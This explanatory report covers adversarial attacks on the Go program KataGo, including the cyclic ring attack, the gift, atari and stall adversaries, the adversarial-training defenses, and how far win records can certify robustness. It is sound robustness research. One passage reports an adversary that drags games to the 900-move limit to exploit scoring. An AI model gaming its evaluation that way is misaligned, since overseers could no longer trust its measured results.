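Other methods aim for an equilibrium more directly. Counterfactual regret minimization adjusts each decision according to how much better the alternatives would have done, and programs using it have beaten professional poker players. It is hard to apply to games with as many positions as Go. DeepNash, a DeepMind program, modifies the learning process so that play settles toward an equilibrium instead of cycling. It plays Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a game tree $10^{175}$ times larger than Go's. The approach can therefore handle a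 very large game, but DeepNash still relies on a neural network that learns from the games it plays, so it could misjudge positions that rarely come up.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that training with PSRO or DeepNash might uncover strategies like the cyclic attack and teach the program to resist them. Neither they nor Wang and colleagues tested this, and there seems to be no other published test. In the closest experiment, iterated adversarial training, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker against KataGo and training KataGo to resist it, but KataGo remained vulnerable to new cyclic attacks.

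## Did training on the attack fix it?

Rings rarely come up in self-play, so the obvious remedy is to add them. David Wu began doing this in mid-December 2022, using game records that Wang and colleagues had shared with him. He hand-picked positions in which the cyclic attack was under way and started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games, or one in 1,250, from them. This is a mild form of adversarial training, in which developers add examples of an attack to a system's training so that it learns to resist the attack. He left the other games unchanged to preserve KataGo's ordinary strength.

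Wu spent several hours adding contrasting examples, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. Without them, the network might have learned to treat every ring as doomed. He did not know whether such a small share of games would have any effect. As online players found other arrangements of rings that fooled KataGo, he added some of those, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

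The training worked against the attack it targeted, though it took months. The last network from before this training lost all 50 test games against the original cyclic adversary at 200 visits. The May 2023 network lost 118 of 2,000 games (5.9%) without search and none of 400 with 1,600 visits.

### Retraining the adversary

Wang and colleagues then trained the same adversary further against the defended networks. After another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 188 of 400 games (47%) against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. At 100,000 visits it won 7 of 40, which is consistent with a true win rate from about 7% to 33%. It still won by capturing rings, but in the sample game they show, the ring had moved from the corner to the middle of one side.

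The retrained adversary also got worse at beating the 2022 network it had first trained against, with its win rate dropping from 97.3% to 55.8%. So it had not simply added a new attack to the old one. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the team's website, describes KataGo's defense as partially successful because it stopped the original adversary but not the retrained one.

The new attack was harder to find. Starting from random weights, the original adversary reached a 65% win rate at 4,096 visits against the 2022 network with the ban on passing after 750 GPU-days, and 94% after 1,206. The retrained version reached 47% after almost as much additional compute as its original 2,223 GPU-days. Two crashes wasted some of this compute, and the team stopped for a conference deadline while the win rate was still rising. From a rough reading of the curve, they guessed that reaching 90% would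 take about 10,000 GPU-days, over four times the original adversary's entire training.

KataGo's developers also changed the network's design. According to KataGo's training news, they uploaded the first network of a new convolutional type in March 2023, and networks of this type were the strongest by the end of the year. Tseng and colleagues attacked the strongest one from December 2023. Since the defense began, it had trained on over three times as much data as the May 2023 network had.

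The researchers trained the retrained adversary for another 1,098 GPU-days. As KataGo released new networks over the following months, they regularly replaced the victim with the latest one, so they called the result the continuous adversary. It won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

The stones that the new adversary places inside the ring have nearly the same shape in every game, whereas the original adversary used a variety of shapes. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had blocked many versions of the attack, which pushed the adversary toward the few that still worked. In one game at 65,536 visits, the adversary formed a group in the center, and KataGo had loosely surrounded it by move 98. KataGo could still have saved the ring at move 210 but didn't, and the adversary captured the ring at move 217 and won by 128.5 points.

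### A gift of two stones

Tseng and colleagues also looked for weaknesses in KataGo unrelated to rings. They trained an early version of the original cyclic adversary, from before it had learned to attack rings, against the December 2023 network. The adversary found what they call the gift attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then can't capture one in return.

In a simplified example of the mechanism, three points lie in a row, with a white stone in the middle and both ends empty. White adds a stone at one end. Black plays at the other end and captures both white stones. White could normally capture Black's new stone by playing in the middle again, but the superko rule forbids this because the board would look exactly as it did before White added the second stone. Black therefore has time to fill the middle point and turn the empty end into an eye. If Black's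 surrounding group was dead for lack of that eye, it is now alive.

As in a ko fight, KataGo (White) could escape by first making a threat elsewhere that Black has to answer, so the attack works best when KataGo has few such threats.

The mistake is odd because KataGo trained with superko rules and its network receives an input marking the moves those rules forbid. The gift would gain KataGo nothing even without the rules. *Beyond the Board* calls the mistake inexplicable, and nobody seems to have published an explanation.

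*Positional adversarial training*, a page of annotated games on the team's website, follows one game in detail. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. The adversary then placed stones inside KataGo's territory, where KataGo could eventually have captured them with correct play. At move 206, KataGo first offered two stones for capture, which was still harmless, and it repeated the offer several times. At move 263 the adversary made one eye for its dead group at the top, so capturing stones there could now give the group the second eye it needed to live. KataGo allowed this at move 344. It was still ahead, but at move 366 it made the same mistake on the left side and lost the game.

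The gift adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, above the estimated superhuman threshold of 64. Its total training took about 6% as much compute as the victim's. The adversary searched slightly more than the victim in these games, using 600 visits, but extra search was not the main reason it won. Tseng and colleagues reduced the search of this adversary and of two later ones with similar limitations, while leaving the victims at 512 visits. The three adversaries still won between 55% and 91% of games with 64 visits, and between 13% and 29% with no search.

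The gift attack's win rate falls sharply when KataGo searches with more than 1,024 visits. Pelrine's explanation is that the attack works only if KataGo searches the area enough to favor the gift but not enough to find the reply. The damage always comes a small, fixed number of moves later, so a deeper search finds it, whereas the danger to a ring can lie much further ahead.

The adversary was also narrowly specialized. It won no games against the 2022 network, even when that network used only 4 visits. Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudge the same positions, so the weakness was not new. He thinks the adversary was specialized in steering the December 2023 network into them. As with the cyclic attack on other Go programs, a failed attack didn't mean that the victim understood the position.

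The team had to close a loophole in their own training. Games were limited to 900 moves, after which the computer scored the board as it stood. The adversary learned to drag games out to the limit with long ko fights, possibly because it could stop while temporarily ahead. When the researchers counted such games as losses, the share of games reaching the limit fell from 59% to 22%. They then made the penalty worse than the heaviest possible normal defeat, and the stalling stopped.

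### A new patch and a bigger ring

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift and continuous adversaries to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the continuous adversary won 3% of its games at 4,096 visits, down from 65%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits. The continuous adversary's results also worsened faster than the original adversary's had after the first patch in 2022.

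Tseng and colleagues responded by taking the cyclic adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and training it against the May 2024 network for only 293 GPU-days. The resulting big adversary, which builds a larger and more elongated ring, won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. They stopped training while its win rate was still rising, because games against a deep-searching victim take a lot of compute.

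The bigger ring also worked against networks the adversary had not trained against. The adversary won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, while the continuous adversary won 27%. So the weakness probably existed before the February patch. Tseng and colleagues guess that the continuous adversary had settled early on a narrow version of the attack that was hard to improve.

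### Nine rounds of attack and defense

KataGo's developers added training positions only after somebody had found a successful attack. Tseng and colleagues tried to speed this up with iterated adversarial training, which alternates between improving the victim and the adversary. They began with the 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary, and trained the victim first in each round.

Their training emphasized the attack much more than Wu's did. The victim played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself. These were full games, so no Go expert had to pick positions. The victim learned only from its own moves, so a game against the adversary gave it about half as much policy training data as a self-play game. The 18% of games therefore provided about 10% of the data. In earlier trials, KataGo often became much weaker at ordinary Go when adversary data made up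 20% or more of the mix, and it learned the defense more slowly when the share was 5% or less.

In each round, the victim quickly learned to win over 95% of games against its current opponent at 256 visits, though it rarely reached 100% and remained vulnerable with very little search. It could still defend against the earlier attacks, probably because its training data included games from every previous round.

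The adversaries kept finding new versions of the same attack. In the first round, the adversary kept a small living group inside the ring. In the second, it built a very large one. From the fourth to the sixth, it marked out its own territory and let the victim invade, which cut off the group that would end up inside the ring. Later adversaries used ko fights inside the ring, and the last one settled on a small diamond of stones.

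To a person, these attacks are essentially the same, and someone who knows how to stop one would almost certainly know how to stop them all. Tseng and colleagues say that a human could stop every type of ring attack they found except one by simply capturing the weak group inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring. In the exception, described below, KataGo fills its own last liberty when almost any other move would stop the attack. The network seems to have learned to handle particular shapes without learning what they have in common.

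After the ninth round of defense, the victim beat all the earlier adversaries. Tseng and colleagues then trained a final adversary against this network without training the network any further. The adversary won 59% of games against the network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had never trained against more than 512. It also won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which had gone through a separate defense.

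The final adversary beat the networks from rounds 5, 6 and 8, even at 4,096 visits. Those networks might have seemed close to safe earlier, because the adversaries from their own rounds did badly against them at 16 visits or more. Those earlier adversaries had probably got stuck on poor versions of the attack, and the team had stopped training two of them fairly early.

### An attacker from outside

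The final adversary had trained against every intermediate version of the victim, an advantage that a real attacker might lack. Tseng and colleagues therefore tested the nine-round network against two adversaries that had trained against only its final version.

They trained the atari adversary, named for leaving many of its own stones in atari, from the same early version of the original adversary that they had used for the gift attack. It gets KataGo to form a ring that includes several bamboo joints, shapes made of two parallel pairs of stones with a gap between them. These are normally strong, because if the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the owner can connect at the other. The adversary surrounds the ring and threatens to split one of the joints. KataGo connects it, which fills the ring's last liberty, and the adversary captures the ring. KataGo could have escaped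 by capturing one of the stones in atari instead.

This adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the nine-round network's compute. But at 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and further training had stopped helping. The team started the second adversary from the finished version of the original one, hoping it would find a stronger attack. After 211 more GPU-days, it won 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. This stall adversary begins by passing several times. When it plays Black, that works only because a KataGo setting prevents the victim from winning at once by passing in reply. Tseng and colleagues think the adversary would have found another ring attack if trained without this setting.

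At 512 visits, the nine-round network should still be well above human level, since it is only slightly weaker than the 2022 network. So both adversaries beat a superhuman program, but neither did well against deep search. More compute might have changed this, since the original cyclic adversary had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before suddenly finding an attack that worked against deep search. Such an attack on the nine-round network does exist, because the final adversary won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits, but neither outside adversary found it.

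### The cost in ordinary strength

In normal games at 4,096 visits each, the undefended 2022 network beat the nine-round network 66% of the time, a difference of roughly 110 Elo points. Tseng and colleagues estimate the nine-round network's rating at 5,017, which is still more than 1,100 points above the best human rating on record. Most people who play or study with KataGo would find such a loss hard to notice, but it would matter more to its developers, who want the strongest program they can train.

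The 2022 network therefore beat the nine-round network more often than the final adversary did (59%). But it won by playing better Go, and training it took 77% as much compute as training the nine-round network, compared with 26% for the final adversary.

KataGo's own networks kept getting stronger while they trained on the ring positions. Nobody has published a comparison with an otherwise identical network trained without those positions, so a small loss of strength could have gone unnoticed. A large loss is unlikely, because only a few tenths of a percent of games were affected.

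### How much compute did the attacks need?

In the table, relative compute is the adversary's total training compute divided by the victim's. The adversary's total includes the training of any earlier adversary that the researchers started from. The nine-round network's total includes the training of the adversaries it trained against. All adversaries used 600 visits.

| Victim | Adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Relative compute |
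|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network | original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 network | retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 network | gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 network | continuous | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 network | continuous | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 network | big | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 network | big | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine-round network | final | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
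| Nine-round network | final | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine-round network | atari | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine-round network | atari | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Nine-round network | stall | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Nine-round network | stall | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |

Wang and colleagues give 14% for the first attack, not 10%, because the two papers give different numbers of GPU-days for the 2022 network's training:

$$\frac{2{,}223}{15{,}881}\approx14\%,\qquad \frac{2{,}223}{21{,}681}\approx10\%.$$

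KataGo's records give the compute for an earlier training run but not for the later phase that relied on volunteers' computers, so both teams estimated the later phase from the earlier run. Wang and colleagues assumed that each piece of training data from the later phase took at least as much compute as the earlier run's average, which gives a lower bound. Tseng and colleagues used only the last part of the earlier run, when KataGo had moved to larger networks, and added 25% because the later phase used more search per move. Their figure is probably closer to the truth, though they call the 25% adjustment crude.

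The percentages can mislead in two ways. KataGo's developers spent most of the victims' compute on making them better at Go, so any attack takes a smaller percentage of a larger victim's compute, even if that victim is no easier to exploit. And an attacker who already has an earlier adversary needs only the additional training, which for the big adversary was 293 GPU-days, or about 0.7% of the May 2024 network's total.

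### Were the defenses making progress?

Defending against a known attack took little compute. Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used 282 GPU-days to train the victim and 5,114 to train the adversaries, about 18 times as much. If every new attack takes that much more compute than the defense against it, attackers might eventually lack the compute to continue against a developer who keeps training.

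The best evidence that attacks were getting harder comes from comparing adversaries that began without access to a successful attack. The original adversary trained for 1,206 GPU-days and won 94% of games against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits. The atari adversary trained for 1,401 GPU-days and won 4% against the nine-round network with the same search. Each result comes from a single training run, and luck plays a large part in these runs, but the difference is large, and the stall adversary had a similarly low win rate of 5%.

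KataGo's own networks give less reason for optimism. By May 2024, KataGo's network had trained on 4.7 times as much data since the defense began as it had by May 2023. Yet the big adversary beat the May 2024 network in 75% of games, after much less additional training than the retrained adversary, which had beaten the May 2023 network in 47%. Tseng and colleagues had improved the attack's training settings, for example by playing more games on the full-sized board and by making the victim play in training more as it would in testing, so the higher win rate doesn't mean that the defense made KataGo easier to beat. But it does show that the earlier guess of 10,000 GPU-days for a 90% win rate was a poor guide to how much protection the defense would give, since a better training setup or a luckier start can reduce the compute an attack needs by far more than a patch increases it.

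None of the defended networks was safe. A developer has to protect against every version of an attack, because an attacker needs only one that works. The defenses gave KataGo some protection against old adversaries and against attackers with little compute, especially when it searched deeply, but it still could not judge rings reliably.

Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might still work. Finding enough attacks is difficult because most of the compute goes into training adversaries, so they suggest looking for methods that find attacks faster. Another possibility is to update the victim while an attacker is learning to beat it, which would remove one of the attacker's main advantages, a fixed victim.

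### People against the defended network

Pelrine also tried the new attacks himself on the December 2023 network, again studying the adversaries' games beforehand and playing without a computer's help.

He made the gift attack work only when KataGo used no search. In that March 2024 game, he prepared three places where KataGo might offer two stones, and it made damaging gifts in two of them. Getting the gifts was fairly easy, but he had to keep KataGo's lead small enough for them to decide the game. His attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never offered a gift. He thinks a person can't balance the value of moves across the whole board precisely enough.

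The continuous adversary's attack was the hardest to copy. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts before he won a game at 512 visits in May 2024. He could build the ring and the distinctive shape inside it, but KataGo kept responding to the danger in time. In the game he won, his decisive move threatened to cut off a large tail of stones attached to the ring and also filled one of the ring's liberties. KataGo let him take the tail, which would have been a reasonable sacrifice if it had then saved the ring. But it played elsewhere, and the ring died. KataGo also misplayed the critical move when given 4,096 visits, so Pelrine believes people could win at higher settings too.

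The big ring was much easier, and Pelrine won at 4,096 visits on his third attempt, in July 2024. He gave the stones around the ring plenty of liberties, so KataGo would have to detect the danger further in advance. At move 142, KataGo made an eye for the ring, which suggests it had detected some threat. But it did not stop him from walling the ring off, and at move 232 it missed its last chance to save it.

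These wins show that a person could still beat KataGo at a superhuman setting by exploiting rings, even after it had trained on ring positions for a year. They don't give a reliable success rate, because they were single wins by an expert who knew what to look for.

### KataGo since 2024

The May 2024 network is the newest KataGo network with a published test against an adversary trained to beat it. KataGo's developers began releasing larger and stronger networks the same month. Tseng and colleagues did not attack those larger networks because they would have had to adapt their software first. In July 2024, Pelrine beat the older December 2023 network.

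KataGo's development has continued since then. Its *Releases* (2026) describes a version from 25 May 2026 as mainly bug fixes with better Mac support, and *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*, a KataGo page on a site that tracks software releases, lists later versions up to 1.18.1. The project has also adopted the transformer-based networks that AI Sensei announced in 2026. No one seems to have published an attempt to train a new adversary against any of these newer networks, and Wu does not seem to have said publicly that they are immune to ring attacks, so their resistance to a new attack is unknown. All three earlier KataGo networks that had trained on ring positions and faced a newly trained adversary were vulnerable.

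## What can a record of wins certify?

People have to judge KataGo's newest networks mainly by their record in ordinary games. How well that record supports a claim about the program depends on whether the claim is that it is strong, reliable or robust.

A few hundred games against rated opponents can show that a program is strong, meaning that it beats the opponents it typically meets. KataGo's ratings and matches support this claim about KataGo. Reliability means that the program rarely fails in the conditions in which people will use it. Testing this takes many more games, played in those conditions, because the failures are rare.

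A claim of robustness means that no opponent someone could afford to produce can make the program fail. Let $w(o)$ again be the program's expected result against an opponent $o$, and let $c(o)$ be the cost of producing that opponent. The program is robust up to a budget $B$, with a tolerated loss rate of $\varepsilon$, if

$$w(o)\ge 1-\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } o \text{ with } c(o)\le B.$$

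Wins against other opponents cannot establish this claim, however many there are, because a single adversary trained with little compute could still refute it. A proof would establish it, but a proof is only realistic on tiny boards. According to Tseng and colleagues, David Wu considers Go on an 8×8 board "tentatively (non-rigorously) solved", because KataGo seems to have found most of the best opening lines. Their adversaries did win on boards of that size, but the games looked ordinary, and the adversaries probably won because White's compensation was too small. On a full-sized board, the best available evidence comes from a serious search for an opponent that wins.

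KataGo's tens of millions of self-play games don't directly support any of these claims. The same network plays both sides, so it wins half its games no matter how well it plays.

Greater strength doesn't imply greater robustness either. Tseng and colleagues tested their transformer, and a convolutional network they had trained for comparison, at many points during training. As both networks got better at ordinary Go, they also became more vulnerable to the original cyclic adversary, which their steadily improving ratings would not have revealed.

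### A thousand games without a loss

Suppose a program wins 1,000 independent test games in a row. If its true loss rate is $p$, the chance of such a record is $(1-p)^{1000}$. The usual 95% upper bound is the loss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{1000}=0.05,\qquad p\approx0.003.$$

The tester can therefore be fairly confident that the program loses no more than about 0.3% of its games, since the bound for a clean record of $n$ games is roughly $3/n$. The bound applies only to opponents from the same source as the ones in the test. It also assumes that the games are independent, and a thousand games that repeat a few openings against one opponent contain much less information.

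Suppose a share $q$ of opponents use the cyclic attack and win 97% of their games, and the program beats everyone else. Its overall loss rate is $0.97q$, and the chance that 1,000 test games include at least one attacker is $1-(1-q)^{1000}$.

| Opponents who use the attack | Chance that 1,000 games include one | Overall loss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0.01% |
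| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| all | 100% | 97% |

If one opponent in 100,000 uses the attack, the tester would need about 300,000 games for a 95% chance of seeing it. The 0.3% bound would still be correct, because the program would lose less often than that. But once everyone learned the attack, the program would lose nearly every game.

In the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu wrote that large, vulnerable rings probably occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games. Among top professionals, he said, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news. Adding ring positions to a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's training games had changed its judgment dramatically, so he thought the natural rate was much lower than that. Nobody knows how often opponents attacked rings before 2022, but they would have had to notice the ring and attack it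 correctly. An attacker using the cyclic attack doesn't have to wait for a ring, because the attack creates one.

The transformer's public games show that a long record may reveal little about a program's weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues ran it at 65,536 visits per move on the Go server KGS. It played 1,000 ranked games there, mostly against people and usually giving them a head start of one to six stones, and climbed to ninth place. Yet Pelrine and the retrained adversary both beat it with ring attacks at that number of visits, and Pelrine found his attack easier than any he made on the defended KataGo network.

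### How long must a clean record be?

Engineers faced a version of this problem long before neural networks played Go. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how much confidence testing can give in software that must almost never fail. Suppose a program has run for $t_0$ hours without a failure, and the tester began with no opinion about its failure rate. The chance that it will run for another $t$ hours without a failure is then

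$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

If software has run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without failing is 50%, and the chance that it will run another 10,000 is about 9%. A common requirement for airliners was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To have even a 50% chance of running for a billion hours (about 114,000 years) without failing, the software would first have to run that long without failing.

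A tester who already has good reasons to trust the software needs less testing, but then most of the confidence comes from those reasons. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the tester runs the software for only a thousand hours and wants to claim a 50% chance that it will run for a million hours without failure. To make that claim, the tester essentially has to believe it before the test begins.

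Finding and repairing faults has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from tests of a command-and-control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

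Repairs can introduce new faults, as KataGo's ban on passing did, so a record from before a repair doesn't fully apply to the repaired program.

Long tests are easier to run in Go than in aviation, because thousands of copies of a program can play at once. Making the tests representative is harder. Littlewood and Strigini warn that test conditions must statistically match the conditions of use, and that nobody knew how to use a result from one environment to predict results in another. A change of opponent is enough to change KataGo's environment.

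Their calculations also assume that failures come at random. But a fault that would appear by chance once in 5,000 years can appear in every game once an opponent knows how to trigger it. Their limits are therefore too optimistic for claims of robustness.

Safety standards have partly reflected these limits. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote, guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed a lower risk had to add separate safety mechanisms. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but also notes that extremely high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

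### Would a person have done better?

A claim of robustness needs a definition of failure and a limit on the attacker. Tseng and colleagues propose three definitions of robustness, based on human ability, the compute needed to train an attacker, and how much extra search helps the victim.

A program fails the test of human robustness if a person of ordinary skill who took over some of its decisions would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. In the full definition, an all-knowing observer chooses when the person steps in but gives no hint about what to do. Otherwise, the person would have to foresee the program's mistakes or play better than it throughout.

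The word "intentionally" excludes lucky habits. Some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead, which can ruin an attacker's plan. They would lose this protection as they learned that such moves are usually a waste.

KataGo and all the defended versions clearly fail this test, because an amateur who took over at the right moment could stop the known attacks almost every time. Against the gift attack, for example, the amateur would connect the stones that KataGo gives away.

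Whether a program counts as human-robust depends on which opponents the definition includes. Tseng and colleagues describe an almost all-powerful opponent that beats any computer but resigns as soon as it detects that it is playing a human. No practical program could be human-robust against that opponent, so the definition has to exclude such contrived cases.

The definition can also be too lenient. A program could lose every game to an adversary that took little compute to train and still meet the definition, if the adversary's traps were too difficult for people of ordinary skill to set. That would be a serious weakness in a system that is supposed to be better than people.

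### How much compute does an attacker need?

Training-compute robustness avoids the comparison with people. Let $C(a)$ be the compute needed to train an adversary $a$, and let $u(a,\pi)$ be its win rate against the victim $\pi$. For a chosen level $p$, the victim's robustness is

$$R_p(\pi)=\min\{\,C(a): u(a,\pi)\ge 1-p\,\},$$

where the adversary may use no more compute per move than the victim. At the 50% level, $R_{0.5}$ is the least training compute that produces an adversary able to win at least half its games.

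The gift adversary stayed well within the limit on compute per move, even though it used more visits than its victim (600 against 512). Only about half of its visits ran the victim's large network, and the rest ran its own, which is far smaller. Its search therefore took about as much compute as 300 of the victim's visits.

The big adversary won 56% of its games against KataGo's May 2024 network at 65,536 visits, after a total of 3,671 GPU-days of training. The network's $R_{0.5}$ at that setting is therefore at most 3,671 GPU-days, or about 9% of the compute used to train the network. The final adversary won 42% of its games against the nine-round network at 65,536 visits, which does not bound $R_{0.5}$. At 4,096 visits it won 59%, so $R_{0.5}$ at that setting is at most 7,337 GPU-days.

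These figures are all upper bounds. Each attack shows that a certain amount of compute was enough, but another attack may need less. A defender would like to know the minimum, but Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can search every possible training method to find it. The compute used to train the victim is always a trivial upper bound, because a copy of the victim wins half the games. An adversary is therefore informative only if it needed much less compute than the victim.

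The measure also depends on how much access the attacker has to the victim. An attacker who can read the victim's weights can copy them without any training, so $R_{0.5}$ is zero. With less access, $R_{0.5}$ is above zero.

Reported training compute leaves out part of the effort behind an attack, and the figure is sometimes adjusted. Tseng and colleagues used 703 GPU-days to train the adversary in the first round of their iterated defense, but they counted only 238 to correct for an inefficient setting they had chosen. The adjustment is reasonable for estimating how little compute an attack needs, but the adjusted figure understates what this one used. Training compute also excludes human study. Pelrine trained no network to carry out his attacks, but he relied on game records from adversaries that had taken thousands of GPU-days to train.

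### Does thinking longer help?

Tseng and colleagues call their third definition, inference-compute robustness, more speculative. It measures how quickly a program's win rate against an attacker rises as the program gets more compute per move. A robust program should be able to correct its mistakes if it has time to check its work.

For comparison, they measured how quickly a program improves against a copy of itself that keeps a fixed amount of search. Rating estimates for the 2022 network suggest that the normal rate is roughly 600 Elo points for an eightfold increase in search, from 512 to 4,096 visits, so the program should win about 97% of games against the copy with less search. By this measure, the 2022 network was far from robust against the original cyclic adversary, since going from 4,096 to ten million visits, more than 2,400 times as many, raised KataGo's win rate only from about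 3% to 28%.

The defended networks also needed more search to beat their strongest adversaries than to beat themselves. They did fairly well by this standard against the gift and atari adversaries, whose win rates fall quickly when the victim searches deeply. Yet those adversaries, trained with little compute, had won most of their games at 512 visits because the victim made mistakes that an amateur would have avoided. Whether a program counts as robust to an attack can therefore depend on the definition of robustness.

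Rapid improvement with more search doesn't show that a program is safe at the setting people use. Few players could wait for ten million visits per move, even if that much search solved the problem. As with training compute, testers can measure improvement only against the attacks they have found, and the program may improve much more slowly against others.

### Is KataGo superhuman?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that a program should not be called superhuman if strong amateurs can beat it. The explainer's original title described Go as "unsolved", but the author changed it because readers objected that a game is solved only when somebody has worked out the result of perfect play. A program can be superhuman without coming close to solving the game.

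Others defend the word "superhuman" because the attackers had unusual advantages. One reader of the explainer imagined someone with unlimited access to a simulation of Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, who queried it millions of times to find a way to beat him. The reader thought it borderline whether that person would really be the one beating Carlsen. KataGo's attackers had similar access. Wang and colleagues still call KataGo superhuman in the title of their paper.

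The Carlsen comparison is fair about how researchers found the weakness, but it doesn't excuse the mistake itself. Studying a simulated Carlsen might reveal openings that he plays badly, but it seems far less likely to reveal that he repeatedly overlooks a threat that club players learn to check for. Carlsen could also change his play after losing, while a released network keeps the same weights. That makes KataGo an easier target, but learning from losses is also part of why people are hard to exploit.

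Both sides accept the same results, and the people closest to the work now qualify the word "superhuman". Adam Gleave, who heads FAR AI, told Scientific American in July 2024 (*Can AI Be Superhuman?*) that his team had started saying "typically superhuman". Wu called strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". These terms are better than calling KataGo superhuman without qualification or refusing to call it superhuman at all, because they convey strength without implying robustness.

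### When an attack search fails

An unsuccessful search for an attack is some evidence of robustness, but how much depends on how likely the search was to find an attack if one existed. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that an affordable attack exists, and that each training run would find it 30% of the time. After two independent runs fail, the chance that an attack exists is still

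$$\frac{0.5\times0.7^2}{0.5\times0.7^2+0.5}\approx33\%.$$

After ten failed runs it would be about 3%. But runs that use the same method tend to fail for the same reasons, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten independent runs. And nobody knows whether the 30% should be 90% or 1%.

Searches for attacks have failed even against networks with severe weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues report one attempt to attack the 2022 network with an adversary that started from that network's own weights. The adversary found no attack, and its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, though it might have improved with more training. The original cyclic adversary, which started from random weights, learned to beat the same network almost every time.

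A poor training schedule for the adversary can also make a victim look robust. In the fourth round of the iterated defense, the adversary won only 3% of its training games when it first faced the new victim at 64 visits. After more training against an earlier version of the victim, it still won only 5%. The researchers then started it against the new victim at 4 visits, and it progressed to 256 visits. If they had stopped earlier, they might have attributed the adversary's low win rate to the defense rather than to their training schedule.

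The starting point may matter too. Adversaries that started from an early version of the original adversary found new kinds of attack, but those attacks did badly against deep search. Most that started from later versions did better, though the stall adversary did not. A tester should therefore try several starting points and training schedules. Running the same adversary training against a network with a known weakness also helps. If the training can't find that weakness, its failure against another network is little evidence that the other network is sound.

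A defense must also hold up against attackers who adapt to it. KataGo's May 2023 network won all 400 of its test games against the original cyclic adversary with 1,600 visits. By the earlier calculation, the 95% upper bound on its loss rate was about 0.75%. After retraining, the adversary won 47% of its games, even though KataGo was now using 4,096 visits.

The upper bound was correct for the adversary in the test. But a developer who trains a program against an attack and then tests it against the same attack learns only whether the program can stop that attack. A real attacker would see the attack fail and try something else. A fair test gives attackers a substantial budget and lets them run the defended network, train against it and change their method.

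### A model assurance statement

A useful statement about a Go program has to say which opponents it covers, what they could access, how much compute they had, how much the program searched and when the tests took place. For the nine-round network, it might read:

> This statement covers the nine-round KataGo network of January 2024, with its weights fixed, playing on a 19×19 board under Tromp-Taylor rules with 4,096 visits per move. It draws on tests that Tseng and colleagues first reported in 2024. In ordinary play, the network has an estimated rating of 5,017, far above any human. Two adversaries had gray-box access to this network but not to the versions from earlier rounds, and both used 600 visits per move. One trained for a total of 1,401 GPU-days and won 4% of its games, and the other trained for 2,434 and won 5%. A third adversary, which had also trained against every earlier version,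 used 7,337 GPU-days and won 59%. No attacker in the tests was human or could read the weights. We make no claim about other networks, other search settings or attackers with larger budgets.

Leaving out any of these details could badly mislead a reader. If a report omitted the third adversary, the network would appear to lose only about one game in 20 to an attacker. The search setting matters just as much. The first two adversaries won 81% and 91% of their games when the network used only 512 visits. Scientific American reported the 81% figure without the number of visits, so its readers could not tell that this adversary almost always lost at 4,096 visits.

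The date matters because attacks get easier after publication. Once game records of the big adversary existed, Pelrine could copy its method within three attempts. A statement about attack budgets should therefore lapse when someone publishes an attack that needs a smaller budget, even if the network hasn't changed.

A new network needs its own tests, even if the developers trained it in the same way as the old one. Littlewood and Strigini considered how far a good record with earlier products should count. If the first $n$ products of a method all met a standard, and the evaluator began with no opinion about the method, the chance that the next one will meet it is

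$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

Four successes in a row would give only 83%, and even that assumes the new product is similar enough to the old ones for their record to apply.

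## How far does the lesson carry to other AI systems?

KataGo does little harm when it loses a game of Go, so its weakness matters mainly because AI systems used where more is at stake might fail in a similar way. Tseng and colleagues argue that if developers can't make a strongly superhuman program robust in a game as self-contained as Go, they will probably find it even harder to make AI systems robust in open-ended, real-world uses.

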